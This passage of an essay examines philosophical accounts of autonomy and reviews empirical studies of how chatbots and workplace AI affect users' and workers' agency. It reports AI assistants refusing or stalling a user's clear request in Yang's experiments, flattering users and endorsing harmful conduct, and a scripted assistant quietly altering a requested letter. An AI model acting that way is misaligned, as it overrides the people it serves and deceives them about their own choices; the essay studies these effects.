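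Frankfurt compared three addicts who all crave a drug and take it:

- The unwilling addict wants the craving to lose. In a passage that the political theorist Christian Rostbøll quotes, Frankfurt says this addict can call the craving "a force other than his own".
- The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins.
- The willing addict is glad of the craving. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if he ever lost it, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back.

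Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped himself. On a strict version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), an addict is autonomous as long as he has no objection to his addiction. By the same reasoning, a man who watches short videos until two in the morning acts autonomously if he is happy to be moved by the urge to keep watching, but not if he wishes he weren't.

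However, second-order desires also have origins. If a desire becomes mine because I want to have it, that second desire seems to need a third to make it mine, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two replies. Frankfurt looks at how a person's attitudes fit together, while Gerald Dworkin and John Christman look at the process that produced them.

Dworkin originally required that a person identify with her motives and that this identification not result from manipulation, deception or the like, a condition called "procedural independence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* records that he later replaced the first requirement with the capacity to ask whether she identifies with a desire. This fits ordinary life better, since most people seldom stop to consider whether they approve of their everyday desires.

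### How the desire arose

Suppose a man is saving for a particular watch because three friends keep praising it. He wants the watch and likes wanting it, but he doesn't know that the maker paid the friends. Frankfurt's account finds nothing wrong, because the man's desires agree with one another. Christman's account does find something wrong, because it includes the desire's history. In a 1991 article, he proposed roughly these conditions for a desire to be autonomous:

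- The person did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
- Nothing that disables self-reflection, such as hypnosis or terror, explains why she did not resist.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The man's desire for the watch fails the first condition if he would have objected on learning about the payments, and passes if he would not have minded. Christman's addition is important for AI because a system that talks to someone every day could shape both a desire and her approval of it, in which case her approval would not show whether the desire is her own.

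The addition also makes the verdict on the willing addict depend on his past. A poet who took up opium knowing what it does, and who can still think clearly about the habit, might pass. A patient whose doctor lied about the risk, and who only later came to love the drug, probably would not.

### The deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill's 1973 article *Servility and Self-Respect* describes a harder case, a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and moves whenever his job requires it. She considers her own friendships and tastes unimportant compared with his. She isn't afraid of him, and she is proud to serve her family. Hill criticized her for failing to appreciate her own moral standing, but writers on autonomy soon adopted the example.

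A woman who was raised to defer to others, and does so wholeheartedly, easily passes Frankfurt's test. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously choose a life of taking orders. Christman would ask whether she would have resisted her upbringing if she had examined it, but she might examine it and approve, because the same upbringing taught her what to approve of. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* considers a similar woman and suggests that she may lack the capacity to reflect critically on her higher-order values. If so, she would fail Christman's second condition, which requires that capacity. If she has it and still prefers to defer, she meets his conditions for autonomy.

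Some philosophers therefore add that a person governs herself only if she has enough self-respect and self-trust to form her own point of view. This requirement explains what is troubling about the wife, but it could also mean that a nun or a soldier who has thought hard about obedience and chosen it doesn't count as autonomous. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, offers a middle position by treating autonomy as something that happens over time. On this view, a wife who defers now may still be autonomous if she remains able to reconsider.

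It seems best to treat a user's low self-trust as a warning rather than proof. If someone says a chatbot always knows better than she does, an investigator can learn less from her approval of its advice than from the approval of someone who sometimes disagrees with it.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they were sour anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly form to suit the options they have. He distinguished these from deliberate changes of character. A runner who loses a leg and sets out to love chess has adjusted to narrower options, but she knows she is doing it and why.

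A man who says he would rather talk to a chatbot than to people may have compared the two and meant it. Or his friends may have moved away, and he may have stopped wanting company he couldn't get. Asking whether he is content won't distinguish these cases, because he would say yes in both, but giving him the chance of company again might. If two old friends moved in nearby and he soon talked to the chatbot much less, his earlier preference was probably adaptive. If he saw them for a month and then returned to the chatbot, the preference would look more like his own.

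### Willing what one does

None of these accounts requires people to manage alone. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan make this point central to self-determination theory, which counts autonomy as a basic psychological need. For them, a person is autonomous when she acts willingly, even if someone else suggested the action. Someone who relies on others is not independent, but she can still be autonomous if she does not feel controlled.

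The theory sorts motives by how far a person has made them her own. A daughter might visit her mother because her brother will shout at her otherwise, because she would feel guilty if she stayed at home, because she thinks the visits matter, or because looking after family is part of who she is. The first two motives count as controlled and the last two as autonomous, even though the visit is the same. In a study of people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) found that those who had made their culture's practices their own reported greater well-being, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist.

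Philosophers also accept that an autonomous person can rely on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that a person who follows someone else's advice still acts on her own judgement that she should follow it. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, adds that people may take on binding obligations as a result of critical reflection. But researchers who use self-determination theory usually measure autonomy by asking people how willing they feel, and the buyer of the watch would feel entirely willing. Researchers would have to check his answer against the facts about his friends.

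### Manipulation, persuasion and advice

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing her judgement or exploiting its weak points, whereas persuasion gives her reasons and leaves her to weigh them. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines the online kind as hidden influence. Many cases fit this definition, but manipulation can also be open, as when a father tells his children every Sunday that their neglect is killing him. A more useful test is often whether the influence would still work if its target understood it and could think calmly.

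If the chatbot tells the woman to write instead of phoning because her brother tends to interrupt, it is persuading her, since she can check the reason against what she knows of him. If it tells her without any evidence that he will never speak to her again unless she writes tonight, it is playing on her fear. Advice she asked for differs from both because she invited the chatbot's judgement. But she agreed only to honest advice, not to flattery intended to keep her talking, just as a client who asks a financial adviser for help hasn't agreed to hidden commissions.

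It isn't clear that a chatbot can intend anything, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. An investigator can leave both questions open, because flattery has the same effect on a user's judgement whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval may end up with one that flatters them, even though nobody planned it.

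There is evidence that AI influences people in ways they might not endorse. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with nearly 100,000 participants. In the studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, which is closer to the unwilling addict's situation than to the willing one's.

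### The message to her brother

A message the chatbot wrote can still be authentic when the woman sends it word for word, just as people can mean the printed verse in a sympathy card. If she had already decided to tell her brother that she could no longer do weekends, and the chatbot found a kinder way to put it, she was using it as an executive uses a secretary. If she came with only anger, and the chatbot decided that she was in the right and what she wanted from him, much more of the message is the chatbot's.

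To find out, an investigator could go through the conversation with her a week later. She would need some facts she may not have had, including that the chatbot heard only her side of the quarrel. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that researchers led by Myra Cheng found that chatbots tend to agree with people who ask for personal advice, even when they describe harmful or illegal behaviour. Related work by Cheng and colleagues found that talking to such a chatbot about a real conflict makes people less willing to repair the relationship. The investigator would then ask separately whether she endorses the message and whether she endorses the chatbot's influence on it, because the woman might stand by every word and still resent the flattery, or be glad of the help but wish she had telephoned.

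The message itself could have shaped her answer a week later. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 Americans act as investors in an imaginary start-up. Each used a scripted AI assistant to write a letter urging others to invest. The story then changed, and everyone chose to withdraw their money and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, chosen at random, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment. Nothing marked the difference, but the whole letter was on the screen.

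Of these 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they finally wanted suspension, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question them or change their minds than did people whose assistant had obeyed. The letter can't explain all 34 preferences for suspension, because 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring it. The money was imaginary and participants couldn't edit the letter directly, so people may read more carefully when writing to a real brother.

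The experiment still suggests an improvement to the test. People who are asked only afterwards may endorse whatever they have already done, so the investigator should also record what they want before they see a draft. The woman could write one sentence saying what she hopes her brother will understand, then compare it with the message.

### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. They don't count the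 loss of a skill unless she needs it to see, judge or act for herself.

This definition covers more than a lack of endorsement, since it also includes plain false beliefs. The two are still closely related, because endorsement has to be informed, and a person who has the facts wrong may regret a choice that was otherwise her own.

A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. One AI model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings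 were within one level of a human's.

| What may be distorted | Example of the severe level | Most common form | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | Agreeing with what the user already thinks | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Verdicts on someone's character | None found |
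| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Complete scripts to send or follow | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common on topics like the woman's, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, compared with under 1 per cent in software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to those in which people ask for personal advice.

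In about 50 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues summarise, users had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The endorsement test is meant to elicit this kind of verdict, and these users gave it without an investigator prompting them. More users must have regretted their messages than said so, since someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. Some may also have blamed the chatbot because the message was badly received, and would have called it their own if the recipient had apologised.

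The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, in all three categories. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's script and showed signs of regret, which is unsurprising because the researchers used regret to identify these cases. But users who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Users give a thumbs up before they have reflected on the conversation, and often without knowing the facts.

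Moderate or severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations over the year. The researchers can't say why, but they list changes in who gives feedback as one possible cause. They also can't follow a user from one conversation to the next, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

### Testing the assistant instead

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, approached the problem from the other side and tested how chatbots behave. They used AI to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and to mark the replies of 25 models out of ten. The benchmark covers six behaviours:

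- asking a clarifying question when the user has left out something crucial;
- respecting unusual values without steering the user towards conventional ones;
- correcting misinformation that the user hasn't asked about;
- declining to make an important life decision for the user;
- helping a student to learn without giving away the answer;
- refusing to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser.

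In a test of whether models respect users' values, an imaginary user might care more about palindromes than about money and ask for help choosing between them. A model lost marks if it urged the user to choose the money.

Support for agency was generally low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on respecting unusual values. More capable models did not consistently score higher. Developers have since replaced all of the models with much stronger ones, so the scores no longer describe the chatbots people use. The uneven results are still a reason not to sum up a chatbot's support for agency in one number, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

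The benchmark also can't show what any real person would endorse. It penalises a chatbot for agreeing to tell a stressed user whether to leave her job, even though she asked and explained why. She might be grateful for the answer years later. An experienced user may also prefer a quick reply over clarifying questions.

### What daily users report

Many people who use chatbots heavily say they have gained agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). The main participants, who used a chatbot every day, kept video diaries and then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Google's Jigsaw unit paid for the research, though most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

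People reported five kinds of gains: getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their feelings, dealing with others, and finding their way through institutions. One man photographed a broken door and learned the name of the part he needed. A father in Singapore, whose son is autistic, learned enough to judge whether clinicians deserved their reputation. Angela, an American, credited her chatbot with helping her reverse prediabetes, leave her partner, and have an abusive manager dismissed.

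These gains mattered more to people than reliability. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It kept promising that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a cult.

Many of the same people worried about how the chatbot was affecting them. Travis, who valued its help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed it wrote better than she did. People with unstable lives tended to use chatbots for more intimate problems and to report the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and drifted from her friends, said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She may have found real help when she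 badly needed it, and she may also have come to prefer the chatbot because she had lost other company.

Beacock and colleagues recorded what people believe has happened to them. They did not check Angela's blood sugar or ask her manager's employer, and they say some perceived gains may be illusory. They deliberately chose early adopters, so the proportion who report gains can't be generalised to all users. Most participants were nonetheless very sceptical about AI's effects on society. The interviews do show that some people approve of their own use of AI after thinking about its risks, which a thumbs-up rating doesn't show.

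### Following an AI's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute experiment with 2,302 people, recruited to match the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

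People seemed to follow advice about as readily when it was consequential and hard to reverse as when it was trivial. Among people whose problems were rated most severe, 62 per cent followed it. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, but the researchers did not vary the flattery, so it may not be the cause.

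People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same. People who followed the advice were more likely to say it had made them feel better, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

People may have followed the chatbot's advice so often because they agreed with sensible suggestions, so the high rate doesn't show that they surrendered their judgement. A safety filter removed the few harmful suggestions before anyone saw them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification, so the reasons given still affect whether people follow advice. But Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's reports of what they had done, and did not ask whether they would make the same choice again or approved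 of how the chatbot had influenced them. The trial would have tested endorsement if the follow-up had included those two questions.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have faced the gap between impulse and reflection for longer. Many rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. A person who can't stop reading an infuriating post may wish she had never seen it.

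*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

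Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranking's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though it showed them political tweets they liked less.

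The researchers also worked out what each user would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by these answers. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It still showed about as much hostility towards that side. Someone who says yes to a hostile tweet in a survey may feel differently after thinking about how seeing many of them affects her opinion of her neighbours. Survey answers are better evidence of endorsement than clicks, but a quick answer still falls short of informed reflection.

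### The charge of paternalism

A user like Angela could object to this line of inquiry. She is an adult, she has thought about her life, and she says the chatbot has made it better. A researcher who replies that her gains are illusory, or that her preferences have adapted, seems to be putting his judgement in place of hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's autonomy is usually thought to rule out such paternalism, so it would be odd to dismiss her own assessment in order to protect her autonomy.

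Part of the answer is that her account mixes facts with value judgements. A blood test can show whether her prediabetes has gone, and she has no special authority over that, but she does over whether leaving her partner was worth it. Correcting someone's facts and then asking her again isn't paternalism, because she still makes the judgement. It would be paternalism if the investigator kept asking until she gave the answer he wanted, or took the chatbot away when she didn't.

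The evidence gives some support to each side. Sharma and colleagues found severe problems in very few conversations, and Twitter users liked the engagement-ranked tweets a little better on the whole, so nobody should presume that people are wrong about what they use. The finding that advice brought no lasting gain in well-being doesn't refute Angela's claim to have more control over her life, because the trial measured how people felt after one conversation, not how much control they had. But users who had come to believe something false rated the conversation highly, and 11 people in the investment experiment approved and sent a letter that contradicted what they afterwards said they wanted. Users' immediate satisfaction therefore deserves less deference than their considered judgement.

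An assistant that tries to protect people from their impulses can also override them. In another of Yang's studies, six AI models helped a simulated executive think through the dismissal of an employee. After ten rounds of conversation, the executive changed direction and asked for a letter reflecting his new decision. GPT-5.5 always wrote it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 runs. It usually asked him to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models, including these two, received the same request with no earlier conversation, they always complied. Some models therefore treated the executive's earlier thinking, rather than the letter itself, as a reason not to do what he now asked.

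Asking permission is gentler, but it can make people less likely to act. In the investment experiment, one version of the assistant asked whether participants wanted to hear its view before it wrote the cancellation letter. Only 61 per cent sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when the assistant wrote one without asking. Some may have welcomed the pause, while others may have lost the will to do something they had already decided on.

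People can avoid much of this problem by setting the limits themselves. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn how to design software, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant refused and pointed to the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted.

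## Can output gains hide a loss of autonomy?

Employers rarely apply anything like the five tests to a new system. They measure output, and perhaps survey customers or staff. Most warehouse operators would count a headset that made pickers 10 per cent faster as a success, even if it also took away the last decisions the pickers made for themselves.

### The masking argument

Critics of workplace software often rely on some version of this argument:

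1. Employers judge a deployment by output and satisfaction.
2. A faster pace, closer monitoring and standard methods can raise output, and each can reduce workers' discretion.
3. Wages do not fully make up for lost discretion.
4. Output can therefore rise while workers lose autonomy, and the loss will not appear in the employer's records.

A single clear case would be enough to prove that output gains can hide a loss of autonomy. It is harder to establish how often this happens, and a sceptic could accept that it is possible and still think it rare.

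A person can also lose discretion without losing autonomy, so the argument's step from one to the other doesn't always hold. If a picker knowingly gives up her say over the route because she would rather have the money, she is still acting on her own reasons. If the company imposes the headset, or she doesn't understand what she is giving up, she may lose autonomy as well. The claim about wages therefore matters even to someone who cares only about autonomy.

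### What studies of output measure

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of the subject, is a good example of what employers record. It followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and its developers had trained it partly on chats by the company's best agents. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced solved about 30 per cent more.

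Much of the evidence points to augmentation. Agents could ignore or edit every suggestion. Customers treated them more politely, and fewer new agents quit. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still solved more problems than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned from it.

But the company's own measures were the length of a chat, the share of problems solved and customers' willingness to recommend the agent. None of these would reveal whether agents felt they had a say in how they worked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but managers told them that bonuses, usually for targets such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's take-home pay. An agent who preferred to write her own replies might therefore have earned less if they took longer. The best agents increasingly followed the suggestions, although doing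 so slightly lowered the quality of their chats. They may have come to trust the assistant, or they may have been protecting their bonuses. The study doesn't show that anyone lost discretion, but the company's measures would not have revealed it if they had.

One measure of output can also improve while another does not. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly gave some customer-service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that chats got shorter and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings beforehand, using the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. These agents also used it less than others and were more sceptical of it. Making the assistant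 compulsory because of the average gain would have forced it on the people whose work it made worse.

Other researchers have asked people how the work felt. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with the AI. In the first, the AI did everything and the student could only approve or reject the result. In the second, students thought up and outlined the story before the AI wrote it, and in the third they worked with the AI throughout. All three took about the same time, but students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied, and their stories were worse overall than those of students who worked with the AI throughout. A manager who compared only the hours would have missed both differences.

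*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone. Their work was better with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the second task, according to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025). When they went back to working alone, they felt more in control but less interested. Their intrinsic motivation, or desire to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

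If people felt more in control once the AI was gone, they presumably felt less in control while it was helping them, when their work was best. This roughly fits the masking argument. But these were online tasks rather than jobs, and people who have the AI all day might never face a dull second task without it.

### Pace, monitoring and standard methods

The claim that tighter control raises output has mixed support. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly attached suggested completion dates to some of the analysts' cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, even though they are a mild form of pressure that leaves analysts to decide how to do the work.

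Monitoring has a weaker record. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) cites three recent meta-analyses of automated monitoring at work, each pooling the results of many studies. They found more stress but no consistent gain in performance. Where monitoring doesn't raise output, there is no gain to hide a loss of autonomy, and an employer who measured output carefully would have reason to drop the software.

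Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's own experiment compared control by a person with control by an algorithm. They paired 488 people, nearly all of them students, as managers and workers. In each of five rounds, the worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to the exact middle of a line. Both players earned 12 points for each correct slider. The control was a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders, depending on the group. A worker who missed the minimum earned nothing for that round. In some pairs the manager chose whether to impose the minimum, and in others an algorithm chose at random.

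Workers placed about 2.4 more sliders, on an average of roughly 28, when a human manager imposed the minimum than when the manager left them alone. When the algorithm imposed it, their output did not change. Afterwards each worker could send some money to the manager, who would receive three times the amount and could choose how much to return. Workers were less likely to send anything to a manager who had controlled them. A firm that counted only sliders would have missed this damage to trust.

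The managers chose when to impose the minimum, so the comparison between their controlled and uncontrolled workers was not randomized. The minimum also left workers free to move the sliders in any order, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that dictates each step. But it is evidence against the assumption that algorithmic control must raise output.

Some output gains depend on workers not knowing that an AI is involved. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment in which feedback from an AI made employees more productive, but telling them that it came from an AI made them less productive. An employer who wanted the largest gain would therefore have a motive to hide the source. If the employees would have objected to the AI, the extra output would come from an influence that fails the endorsement test.

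A field experiment in a warehouse in Alibaba's network shows that output can also rise without any loss of discretion. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that an algorithm set the workload of all 50 pickers. Half received their list from a manager, which implied that he had a say in it, and half got it by scanning a bar code. Over two weeks, pickers who believed an algorithm had set their load were 17.9 per cent more productive, or 15.6 per cent after adjusting for factors such as time of day. They also thought the process was fairer. The sample was small, but a second field experiment had similar results.

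The two groups had the same decisions to make, so removing decisions cannot explain the difference between them. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* adds that what mattered was the pickers' belief that the process was fair, whether or not it was actually fairer. Their sense of fairness rose although none of them had gained a say in the work, so a satisfaction survey is a less useful check on a deployment. The pickers were also paid by the hour, so working faster did not by itself earn them more.

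*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that people managed by AI can be paid less without losing motivation. If this holds outside experiments, an employer who tracked only motivation would have no warning that workers were worse off.

People may also speed up of their own accord. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months of 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, which offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, their article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. Designers and product managers began to write code, which engineers then had to check and sometimes finish on top of their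 own work.

At first the designers wrote code by choice, since nobody had asked them to. But Ye told Laura Counts, of Berkeley's Haas business school, that extra effort can gradually become what everyone expects. A designer who once chose to write code may then have to. The engineers had less choice from the start, because their extra work came from their colleagues' experiments. Ye also noticed that people spoke of momentum when they described using AI from moment to moment, but of being busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. If surveyed in the middle of a task, they would probably have reported the momentum.

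The research covers one company and is still in progress, and the article gives no output figures. But it describes how a gain in output and a loss of autonomy could come from the same free choices, without any manager tightening control.

### What discretion is worth

Economists have a standard answer to the claim that wages don't compensate workers for lost discretion. If a job gets worse, some workers leave, and the employer has to pay more to keep the rest. This extra pay is called a compensating differential, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith. If it works perfectly, the worker who was only just persuaded to stay is no worse off than before.

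Checking whether output gains hide a loss of autonomy requires knowing how much people value discretion. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to measure this. A participant could make a decision that affected her own earnings and a partner's, or hand it over to the partner. She stated how much effort the partner would have to put in before she would rather hand it over. At exactly that level, she was indifferent between the two options, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes.

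Later, the researchers offered each participant the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each. Someone who cared only about the money should have named the same sum for both. On average, participants put a value about 17 per cent higher on the lottery that matched giving the decision away, so they had passed up better prospects to decide for themselves.

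In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and colleagues asked Americans to choose between hypothetical jobs that differed in pay and conditions. The answers implied that people would give up about 9 per cent of their pay to set their own schedule, and roughly 4 per cent each for a relaxed pace and for choosing how to do their work.

Suppose the warehouse picker earns $720 a week and values her say over route and pace at 10 per cent of her pay, or $72. The company introduces the headset and gives her a 6 per cent raise, or $43.20, which leaves her $28.80 a week worse off. If the headset raises the value of what she picks by $100 a week, the company keeps $56.80 before equipment costs. It could have raised her pay by the full $72 and still kept $28.

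If the headset adds only $60 a week, the company still gains $16.80 after the raise, so it goes ahead. But the picker loses $28.80, so together they are $12 a week worse off. The accounts would show higher output and higher pay, but not the picker's loss.

She might not quit, either. If quitting still cost her $3,600, she would need 125 weeks in a similar job without a headset to recover that amount at $28.80 a week. A steady resignation rate is therefore poor evidence that the raise was enough.

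A colleague who values the same discretion at 3 per cent of pay would be $21.60 a week better off with the headset and the raise. If the pickers who care most about discretion eventually leave, people like him will replace them. Average satisfaction in the warehouse could then rise without the job getting better for anyone who stayed.

Evidence from real wages is limited. If European employers paid extra for lost discretion, the fully platformised workers in AIM-WORK should earn more than similar workers with more autonomy, but their adjusted pay was almost the same. This fits, but doesn't prove, the claim that wages don't fully compensate workers for the loss. Some of these workers may be less skilled in ways the survey couldn't detect, and a premium for lost discretion may have raised their pay to the same level.

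The share of pay workers would give up for discretion is also an imperfect measure of how much it matters to them. A picker who is behind on her rent may refuse to give up even 2 per cent of her pay to choose her own route, because she needs the money for something more urgent. A richer colleague might give up 10 per cent for the same choice. This doesn't mean the poorer picker loses less by having to follow the headset's route.

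### Games on the warehouse floor

Workers who lose discretion may not notice or complain. The sociologist Michael Burawoy offered an explanation in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), a study of a factory where he worked. The factory paid machine operators a bonus for producing more than a quota. The operators treated beating the quota as a game, which they called "making out", and invented ways to speed up their machines. Burawoy got caught up in it too, even though he knew he was increasing the company's profit. He thought the extra money could not explain how hard he worked.

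Burawoy argued that nobody can play a game and question its rules at the same time. The operators had real choices about how to beat the quota, and beating it relieved their boredom. But while they were absorbed in the game, they didn't ask who had set the quota or who gained most from the extra output. He concluded that the factory relied more on workers' consent than on fear.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* applies this idea to Amazon warehouses, using interviews with 16 workers and two years of research that included their online forums. Scanners time the gap between one item and the next, and the system turns these times into an hourly rate. Workers have found many ways round it:

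- A picker with a printer on her cart prints the bar codes for shelves and items, then scans them all from one spot.
- A worker with ten copies of a book scans one copy ten times, then shelves them all together.
- A picker who gets a scattered route logs out for five minutes, so that the system gives the route to somebody else.
- Two friends at neighbouring stations cover for each other, one scanning an item while the other is away, so that the system records no idle time.

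These tricks involve some real discretion, since the workers change the order and method of their tasks. One worker spoke of finding your own way to do the work instead of following the machine. But most of the tricks serve to keep the rate up, and the company sets the rate. A picker who has just worked around the system might well tell an interviewer that she had control over her work. Her manager would see a high rate and might conclude that the prescribed method works, or even that the target was too low.

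The game does not hide everything from the workers. They complained that managers treated them as numbers, and one felt that the numbers were always looming over his shoulder. They also knew they were playing tricks. Burawoy understood what his own game was for and kept playing. The game may therefore hide more from managers and visiting researchers than from the workers. An investigator could get around this by asking a picker what she would change about the target itself, as well as how she meets it.

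### Gains that people misjudge or invent

Sometimes people believe AI has sped up their work when it has slowed them down. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reports this result alongside other studies of programmers that found gains.

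METR repeated the trial with later tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no change. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had kept tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. The slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, which have improved greatly since then.

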